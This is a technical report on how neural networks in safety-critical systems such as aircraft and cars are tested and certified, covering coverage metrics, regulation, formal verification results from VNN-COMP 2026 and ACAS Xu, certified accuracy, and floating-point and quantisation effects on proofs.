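The code that runs a trained network is short. It loops over the neurons in each layer, and for each one it multiplies the inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and, in the most common type of network, replaces a negative sum with zero. The only decisions are whether a loop has finished and whether a sum is negative. Each has a single condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

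One image will normally produce both positive and negative sums, and so achieve full MC/DC on a network with ten million weights. It would probably do the same if the weights were random. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who all work for aerospace companies, also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that structural coverage of a network cannot detect unintended behaviour or reveal missing requirements and insufficient data. In an ordinary program, the purpose of structural coverage is to find unintended behaviour and missing requirements. But a network's behaviour is in its weights, so a gap in the training data, such as a lack of images of children in low sun, does not leave any line of code unexecuted.

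### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure that counts neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is covered if at least one test raises its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / total number of neurons.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the equivalent of statement coverage, counts only the neurons between the input and output layers, and sets the activation threshold t to zero. The DeepXplore tool searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task give different outputs, and also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive.

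A very small network is enough to show how full neuron coverage can miss a fault. Suppose its only input is b, the brightness of an empty road on a scale from 0 to 10, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, b − 2) and h₂ = max(0, b − 4).

The car brakes if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than zero. At b = 10 the neurons give 8 and 6, the result is −4, and the car correctly drives on. This one test covers both neurons. Yet the result is positive for every brightness between 2 and 6, so the car brakes unnecessarily over 40% of the range.

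The case for neuron coverage is that it at least distinguishes between sets of tests. In DeepXplore's experiments, ten random inputs executed 100% of the code but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons. The 10,000 handwritten digits in the standard MNIST test set activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. For networks that detect malicious files, however, their full test set activated 100% of the neurons, after which the measure cannot guide further testing.

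*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments that came close to 100% neuron coverage much sooner, after 25 random inputs. It also reports unusual behaviour that only further tests revealed. The choice of threshold may explain part of the difference from the MNIST figures, since a higher t makes neurons harder to cover. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the tester also states the threshold.

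*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether raising coverage improves a set of tests. The study extended existing algorithms that alter an image until a network misclassifies it, by adding a term that rewards activating more neurons. Tests with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and were biased towards particular output classes. If this holds generally, a team that sets a coverage target could end up with worse tests than a team that ignores coverage.

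Two later studies also cast doubt on coverage as a guide to testing. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated earlier experiments and confirmed that test generators driven by coverage are less effective than those that follow the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that sets of test images revealed, and concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection". It tested seven coverage criteria on six combinations of network and data and five sizes of test set, for a total of 210 configurations. The criteria were plain neuron coverage, four refinements of it and two measures of how far the activations differ from those seen in training.

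*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which traces pathways of neurons through the layers, reports a positive result. In every network it examined, tests that covered more of the "critical" pathways failed significantly more often. The method looks for pathways associated with failures, so the result shows that it can help engineers locate faults. A safety case instead needs evidence that a network which passes tests with high coverage will seldom fail in use.

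Researchers continue to propose new coverage criteria. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage of the paths that represent a network's decision logic. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) treats each layer as a unit and uses four properties of its output distribution to measure how widely the tests spread those outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews that criterion. These criteria measure how varied the tests are inside the network. They do not account for how often the test inputs occur in operation, so they cannot be converted into a failure probability.

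Cofer suggests measuring coverage of the operational design domain instead. When a module has only a few numerical inputs, testers can cover the whole domain with a fine grid. For camera images, Cofer asks whether testers could count scenarios instead of pixels, such as combinations of weather, lighting and pedestrian position.

### What aviation documents require of learned modules

EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls its approach learning assurance. It extends development assurance to training data and the trained network's performance. The guidance is in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must define performance metrics and check them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They must also show that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. Objective LM-04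 calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning limits on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it.

LM-04 requires a number but does not say how small it must be. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what is achievable. If n independent test images come from the operational profile, then with 99% confidence the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

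√(ln 100 / 2n).

For 10,000 images, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. A margin of 10⁻⁵ would require 23 billion images. If no errors occur, the zero-failure formula gives a tighter bound, but a bound of 10⁻⁵ still requires 460,000 images, and it limits the error rate per image, not per hour. An applicant could therefore satisfy the wording of LM-04 with a bound far too loose to support a safety target.

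EASA limits the consequences by initially accepting no learned components at Levels A or B. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA was still working on that step in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A proposed third issue of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes the required evidence as proportionate to the risk and gives no maximum failure rate for learned modules.

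Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, pushed back from June 2026, and supporting documents due in June 2027. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, reports that the first American ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments. The draft covers only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to Level C. It takes what the slides call a performance-based approach, in which system-level requirements determine how well the network must perform. The slides give no single threshold that applies to all modules.

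Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the deployed network, an objection similar to Rushby's complaint about DO-178. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of each network and to show that the deployed system meets them. These include the expected error in use, a statistical level of confidence in the output, and the output's sensitivity to small input changes.

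The FAA has already agreed on a means of compliance for one neural network, a compact one that Collins Aerospace wanted to use in place of a slow algorithm for recommending cruise altitudes. The function is at Level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Cofer notes that Level D testing treats software as a black box and does not address unintended functions, so this agreement avoids the hardest problem.

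Cofer also argues that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be acceptable up to Level A if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour by proof or extremely dense testing. The draft standard excludes even these networks. A limit based only on the level is simple to apply, but it rules out some networks that engineers could analyse thoroughly, while a camera network at Level C falls within the standard's scope.

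### Other standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the existing road vehicle safety standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, choose suitable measures and targets, and argue that the component meets them. The document does not set a general failure rate.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI across industries. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, existing standards combined with additional methods can be sufficient for Class II, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The draft revision of IEC 61508 also uses technology classes. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor to the report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the report's guidance into requirements.

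Two articles of the EU AI Act apply directly to trust metrics. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy achieved. Neither article sets a value, so the provider has to justify one, and some researchers have proposed statistical certificates for this purpose.

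These duties do not apply yet. The original date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

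Aircraft and cars are in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to them directly. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for those sectors. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the 2026 regulation extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. The regulation also moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Any binding number for an aircraft or car with a learned module would therefore have to come from its sector's rules.

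## Proving properties of a neural network

Structural coverage cannot reveal a gap in a network's training data, but a proof about what the network computes can rule out the resulting misbehaviour, provided someone can specify what the network should do.

### The verification problem

A trained network is a fixed function N that turns one list of numbers, the input x, into another, the output N(x). To pose a verification problem, an engineer supplies the network, a set X of inputs and a property P of outputs, and asks whether

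for every x in X, N(x) satisfies P.

Most tools search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates the property P. If the tool shows that none exists, it has proved P. If it finds one, the engineer can study that failure. The tool may also run out of time before determining whether P holds.

The set X can be a whole region of situations. For a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, a global safety property might be "if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, never advise that the way is clear", where X is a range of distances, angles and speeds. Local robustness instead concerns the inputs near a single input x₀, such as one photograph. A network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same label to x₀ and to every input whose numbers each differ from those of x₀ by at most δ. For a photograph, δ limits how much the brightness of each pixel may change.

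*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) also defines a global version of robustness, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must get the same label, and calls it intractable to verify. It is also too strict, because a classifier that gradually moves from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" has to switch labels somewhere, and inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close. A weaker version limits only how much the output scores may change. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) could prove even this weaker version only for small networks, because the tool has to analyse two copies of the network at once.

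### A network small enough to verify by hand

Most of these networks are built from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Take a network with two such neurons,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from −1 to 2,

and suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bound propagation carries ranges through the network, as the interval analysis of the two radar readings did:

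1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 lies between −2 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but does not show whether y can exceed 1.5. It combines the highest value of the first neuron, which occurs only when x = 2, with the lowest value of the second, which occurs only when x ≤ 1.

Splitting the range at x = 1 and keeping x as a symbol gives the exact answer. From −1 to 1 the second neuron is inactive, so y = ReLU(x) ≤ 1. From 1 to 2 both neurons are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Therefore y never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds.

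The split alone is not enough, because plain interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 on the right-hand part. Another cut at x = 1.5 would make the bound tight enough, since the bound is 1 + w on a piece of width w in that part. But proving y ≤ 1.001 this way takes 1,000 pieces. With five inputs, cutting each range into 1,000 pieces produces 10¹⁵ boxes.

### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

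Large networks have too many combinations of active and inactive neurons for a tool to write out the formula for each. Linear relaxation is a compromise that encloses every undecided neuron between straight lines. If z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

Unlike an interval, a straight line still depends on x, so terms from different neurons can cancel. In the example, the upper line for the first neuron is 2(x + 1)/3 and the lower line for the second is a(x − 1), which gives

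y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − a(x − 1).

With a = 0 or a = 1, the right-hand side has a maximum of 2, no better than before. With a = 2/3, the x terms cancel and y ≤ 4/3, which proves the requirement without any split. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes its bounds this way by gradient ascent, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

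If the requirement were y ≤ 1.2, a bound of 4/3 would not prove it, and the tool would use branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron and computes separate bounds for the cases where that neuron is active and inactive. It discards every case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again, until no cases remain or a trial input turns out to be a counterexample. In the example, splitting on the second neuron divides the input range at x = 1.

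Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. However, the number of cases can double with every split, so 300 undecided neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Reluplex and the hardness of the problem

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, the values before and after the ReLU, and lets them disagree for a while. Asked to find an x between −1 and 2 with y ≥ 1.5 in the small network, it would proceed roughly as follows:

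1. Start at x = 0, where y = 0, and raise the first neuron's output to 1.5 so that y = 1.5.
2. That output now disagrees with the neuron's input, so change x to 1.5.
3. The second neuron's input is now 0.5, so raise its output to 0.5. This brings y back down to 1.
4. Repeat the repairs. They push x to its limit of 2, where y is still 1.
5. Split on the second neuron. If it is inactive, y ≤ 1, and if it is active, y = 1. Neither case allows y ≥ 1.5, so there is no counterexample.

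With Reluplex, many neurons never need a split. Katz and colleagues split on a neuron only after five repairs, and often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest. They also tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them, while none of the other solvers solved more than three. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

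Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". A single ReLU can evaluate a clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

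1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up n such results outputs n only if all n clauses hold. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that is.

This result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Tools can solve even some networks built from 3-SAT formulas. The 2026 competition included 100 such networks, built from formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

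### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The standard test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these take up less than three megabytes.

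Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

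Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex. The times below are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
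| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
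| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

A violation can reveal a fault in either the network or the specification. For property 8, the tool found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For property 2, the fault was in the specification. The researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

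Verifiers now solve the whole set quickly. The 2026 competition had 186 problems, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. One of them, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems. The hardware differs from that used in 2017, but property 7 and the four unfinished cases of property 1 are no longer open.

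Earlier certification work had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these had been random and free of failures, the zero-failure formula would give a bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter at 99% confidence. A proof leaves no such uncertainty within the region it covers, but that region can be tiny. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other. That is about one part in 40 million of the full range of inputs. At those speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, so requiring the network not to report that the way is clear is a very modest demand.

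To turn such a proof into a failure probability, an assessor would need to know how often encounters fall inside the region and what happens outside it. The properties also do not establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest proving this by combining their method with an analysis of how the aircraft move.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

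VNN-COMP runs competing tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The heavy penalty suits safety work, where a tool that can give wrong answers (an unsound tool) is worse than one that sometimes gives no answer (an incomplete tool).

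Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the leading scores were:

| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked only seven tools. Vibecheck is new. A team at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

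The winner solved 94% of the problems, but nearly a third of all problems came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Results varied widely between benchmarks, as these figures for α,β-CROWN show:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
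| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone does not determine difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change. Transformers with a two-thousandth of its parameters gave much more trouble, because they contain several kinds of non-linear operation besides ReLU. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would hardly expose a false proof.)

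For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers left out images that a simple method could already verify and allowed 100 seconds per problem, so the percentages also don't estimate how many ordinary images a tool could handle. The traffic-sign result is still discouraging for road vehicles, because no tool proved any of the 45 properties. Those networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 so that they can run on small computers.

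### Certified accuracy

Local robustness at one image means little by itself, so researchers check it at every image in a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. Standard accuracy requires only correct classification.

Konstantin Kaulen contributed a benchmark to the 2026 competition based on six networks produced by certified training, which includes computed bounds in the training objective to make the finished network easier to verify. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images per network. CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet consists of somewhat larger images in 200 classes. A perturbation of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2.

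| Images and perturbation | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

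Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so time-outs should occur only on correctly classified images, and some of the images that timed out may well be robust. The true share of correct and robust images for the first network therefore lies between 66.04% and 66.04 + 6.58 = 72.62%. For the wide network in the second row, it lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network, so a better verifier could raise it without changing the network.

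Certified accuracy is a trust metric that combines proof and sampling. The proof at each image leaves no statistical doubt, but the images are still a sample. If a verifier certified all 10,000 images, and they came from the operational profile, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of about one failure in 2,200 images, at 99% confidence. A plain test with no errors on the same images gives the same bound for unaltered images. Certification adds protection against the worst small change to an image, such as one caused by sensor noise or an attacker.

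The proofs also do not cover the images that lie between the test images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. If each can take five values (the original and two steps either way), the proof for one image covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants. It does not cover a uniform brightening by three steps, or the next image from a moving camera. When the edge of a dark coat moves across a bright road, a colour value may jump from 40 to 200, which is 80 times the permitted change. The proof for one image of a pedestrian therefore does not cover an image of the same pedestrian a moment later.

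### Why "every pedestrian is detected" has no formula

This limitation comes from the difficulty of stating the property, so a faster verifier would not remove it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues split the goal of not running over pedestrians into two parts: the car detects all pedestrians, and it avoids all those it detects. The second part is a property of positions and speeds. The first is hard to state because no formula over pixels defines a pedestrian. A formula that found the pedestrians in any image without mistakes would already be the perfect detector, and the network would be unnecessary.

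Testing needs less of a specification than proof does. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that a network's error rate under the operational profile is its probability of failure on demand. The network N fails on an image x when N(x) differs from the correct answer f(x). To estimate the probability of failure, testers need f(x) only for the images they sample, and a person can supply it by looking at each image, whereas a proof needs f as a formula that covers images nobody has looked at.

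Bensalem and colleagues also observe that robustness verifiers are limited either in the number of neurons they can handle or in the number of input values that may change. The VGG-16 result relaxes the second limit somewhat, but it does not supply the missing specification.

### Properties that engineers can specify

Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, distinguishes learned applications that have a formal specification, typically control tasks, from those that have none, where formal analysis can still address robustness. In a control task each input has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed, so engineers can write requirements as inequalities. In one industrial case Terrier reports, formal analysis established a safe operating domain for a system that monitors offshore drilling platforms for broken anchor lines. In the 2026 competition, both leading tools solved all 80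 problems about the stability of a learned controller for a small drone. For the emergency brake, engineers could verify a learned controller that received the pedestrian's position in this way, but not the network that finds the pedestrian.

One approach for perception networks is to describe how images vary rather than what they show. Engineers train a generative network that produces images from a few parameters, connect it to the network under test, and verify the two as a single network. The set X is then a range of those parameters. In one competition benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, four other parameters control the surroundings, and the network under test must estimate the distance correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties, found counterexamples to 12 and left one undecided. Another benchmark uses the same method for a controller that steers a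 taxiing aircraft using camera images. The winning tool proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted the other.

Defining the permitted changes with a trained image generator makes them far more realistic than independent noise on each pixel. But the proof then covers only images that the generator can produce, and those depend on its training data. If the generator cannot produce images of a child against a low sun, for example, the proof does not cover that situation.

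Engineers can also calculate image changes from geometry. The MetaRoom benchmark derives them from a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes and tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves. The leading tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, for example 10⁻⁵ metres. A car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart, which is 200,000 times as far.

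Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a whole simulator as the specification. Let s be a list of scene parameters, including the number and positions of pedestrians, and let g(s) be the image that the simulator draws from them. The perception network p should recover the parameters from the image to within a tolerance ε:

for every s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

Using a simulator solves the problem of defining a pedestrian, because the simulator starts from a list of where the pedestrians are. SMIRK runs in one, so its developers could in principle replace 4,928 test scenarios with a statement about every scenario in a continuous range of positions and speeds.

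The method is hard to scale because the verifier has to analyse the simulator along with the network. A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of parameters, and engineers would have to translate its drawing code into logic. *CAMUS* uses a much simpler example, in which a short script draws white one-pixel obstacles on a black image and the network must give a warning if any obstacle is in the bottom half. The paper leaves the results to a later version and says that much work on scalability remains before the method can handle real driving simulators.

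Even a completed proof would apply only to simulated pedestrians. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulator to be realistic and to cover sufficiently diverse situations, but no verifier can prove that it meets these requirements. Engineers would have to gather evidence for both by comparing simulated images with real ones, which again requires sampling.

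## The gap between the verified network and the program that runs

Network verifiers usually prove properties of a function on the real numbers. The processor in a car evaluates that function with finite-precision numbers and rounds after almost every operation, and engineers may have stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. A proof therefore covers what the deployed code, number format and processor compute only if someone has accounted for these differences.

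### Why the order of additions changes the result

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation in base 2, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, takes 32 bits and keeps 24 significant binary digits. Double precision takes 64 bits and keeps 53. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴. Calculated from left to right,

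2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double. In the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the result is 1 in both.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and because of rounding, its output depends on the order of the additions, though usually only in the last few digits. The file that stores the network does not specify this order. A software library divides the additions among the processor's parallel units, and the division can vary with the hardware, the library and the number of images processed at once. On some systems it varies from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

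### Quantisation to 8-bit integers

Small embedded processors often lack the memory and speed for single-precision arithmetic, so engineers quantise the network, most often to 8-bit integers. They replace each weight w with the whole number nearest to w/s, where s is a step size chosen so that the results fit between −128 and 127. They quantise each layer's inputs in the same way. The processor multiplies and adds these whole numbers, then multiplies the result by the step sizes at the end.

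Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of the additions no longer matters unless the total overflows. A product of two such integers is at most 16,384, and a signed 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,071 products of that size, which is more than most neurons add up.

The conversion causes much larger errors than floating-point rounding. With a step of 0.01, each weight can change by up to 0.005, so the sum in a neuron with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, could shift by as much as 5. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.09.

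*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) reports that quantisation errors in a set of image classifiers were rare and hard to predict, but significant when they occurred. Inputs near a decision boundary are most at risk. The paper gives no error rate, and "rare" is not precise enough for a safety case. If quantisation changed the answer on one image in 100,000, a test with 10,000 images would have about a 10% chance of including even one such image.

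A proof about the original network can still apply to the integer network if it leaves enough margin. Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every image in a set, the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the score for "no pedestrian" by at least 0.2. If quantisation can change that difference by at most 0.05, the integer network also reports a pedestrian on all these images. If the best available bound on the change is 0.5, the engineer has no proof about the integer network.

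### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the real-number model of the network, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the deployed network. If the order of additions can vary, a practically sound proof must hold for the output of every possible order.

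The verified network and the program that runs can differ even in the sum of three constants. In single precision, adding 1 and 1 and then 2²⁴ gives exactly 2²⁴ + 2. Starting with 2²⁴ and adding each 1 in turn gives 2²⁴, because rounding removes each 1. An interval analysis that uses the first order involves no rounding and returns an interval containing only 2²⁴ + 2. This is correct for the real-number model, but a processor that uses the second order produces 2²⁴, outside the interval.

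Szász and colleagues prove several general results about such sums, which also apply to neural networks because networks contain them:

- Interval analysis that rounds its bounds outwards always encloses the exact sum, whatever order it follows. If it follows the order that produces the lowest floating-point result, its lower bound is also valid for every other order. The same is true of the upper bound and the highest result.
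- If the processor may use any order, then for some inputs and some choice of order, the interval excludes a result that the processor can produce.
- Simple rules, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, do not always find the lowest result.

More advanced verifiers have the same weakness. For a sum of constants, the linear bounds used by tools such as α,β-CROWN reduce to interval analysis. The first two results also hold for another family of tools that uses slightly wider intervals. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is. The difficulty disappears if the deployed program always adds in one known order, because interval analysis can then use the same order, precision and rounding.

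They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. They altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it works normally in some computing environments (98.11% accuracy) and gets almost every digit wrong in others (0.11%). A practically sound verifier should not certify any image for such a network.

| What triggers the wrong behaviour | Environments in which it appeared | Configurations that detected it |
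|---|---|---|
| Number format (single or double precision) | The targeted format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

One objection to the last row is that no environment ever triggered the behaviour. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order of operations a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. The objection doesn't apply to the first row, where the wrong behaviour appeared on ordinary computers, yet every verifier certified the network.

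### How much this matters when nobody is attacking

The eight environments combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. For the network in the second row, changing only the batch size switched the behaviour on or off in three of the four combinations of library and processor. This shows that the order of additions varies in practice, but not that ordinary networks change their answers, because this network was built to magnify small differences. Statistical testing requires the tested program to be the one that goes into service, and a laboratory that processes images in batches of ten may not be running quite the same program as a car that processes them one at a time.

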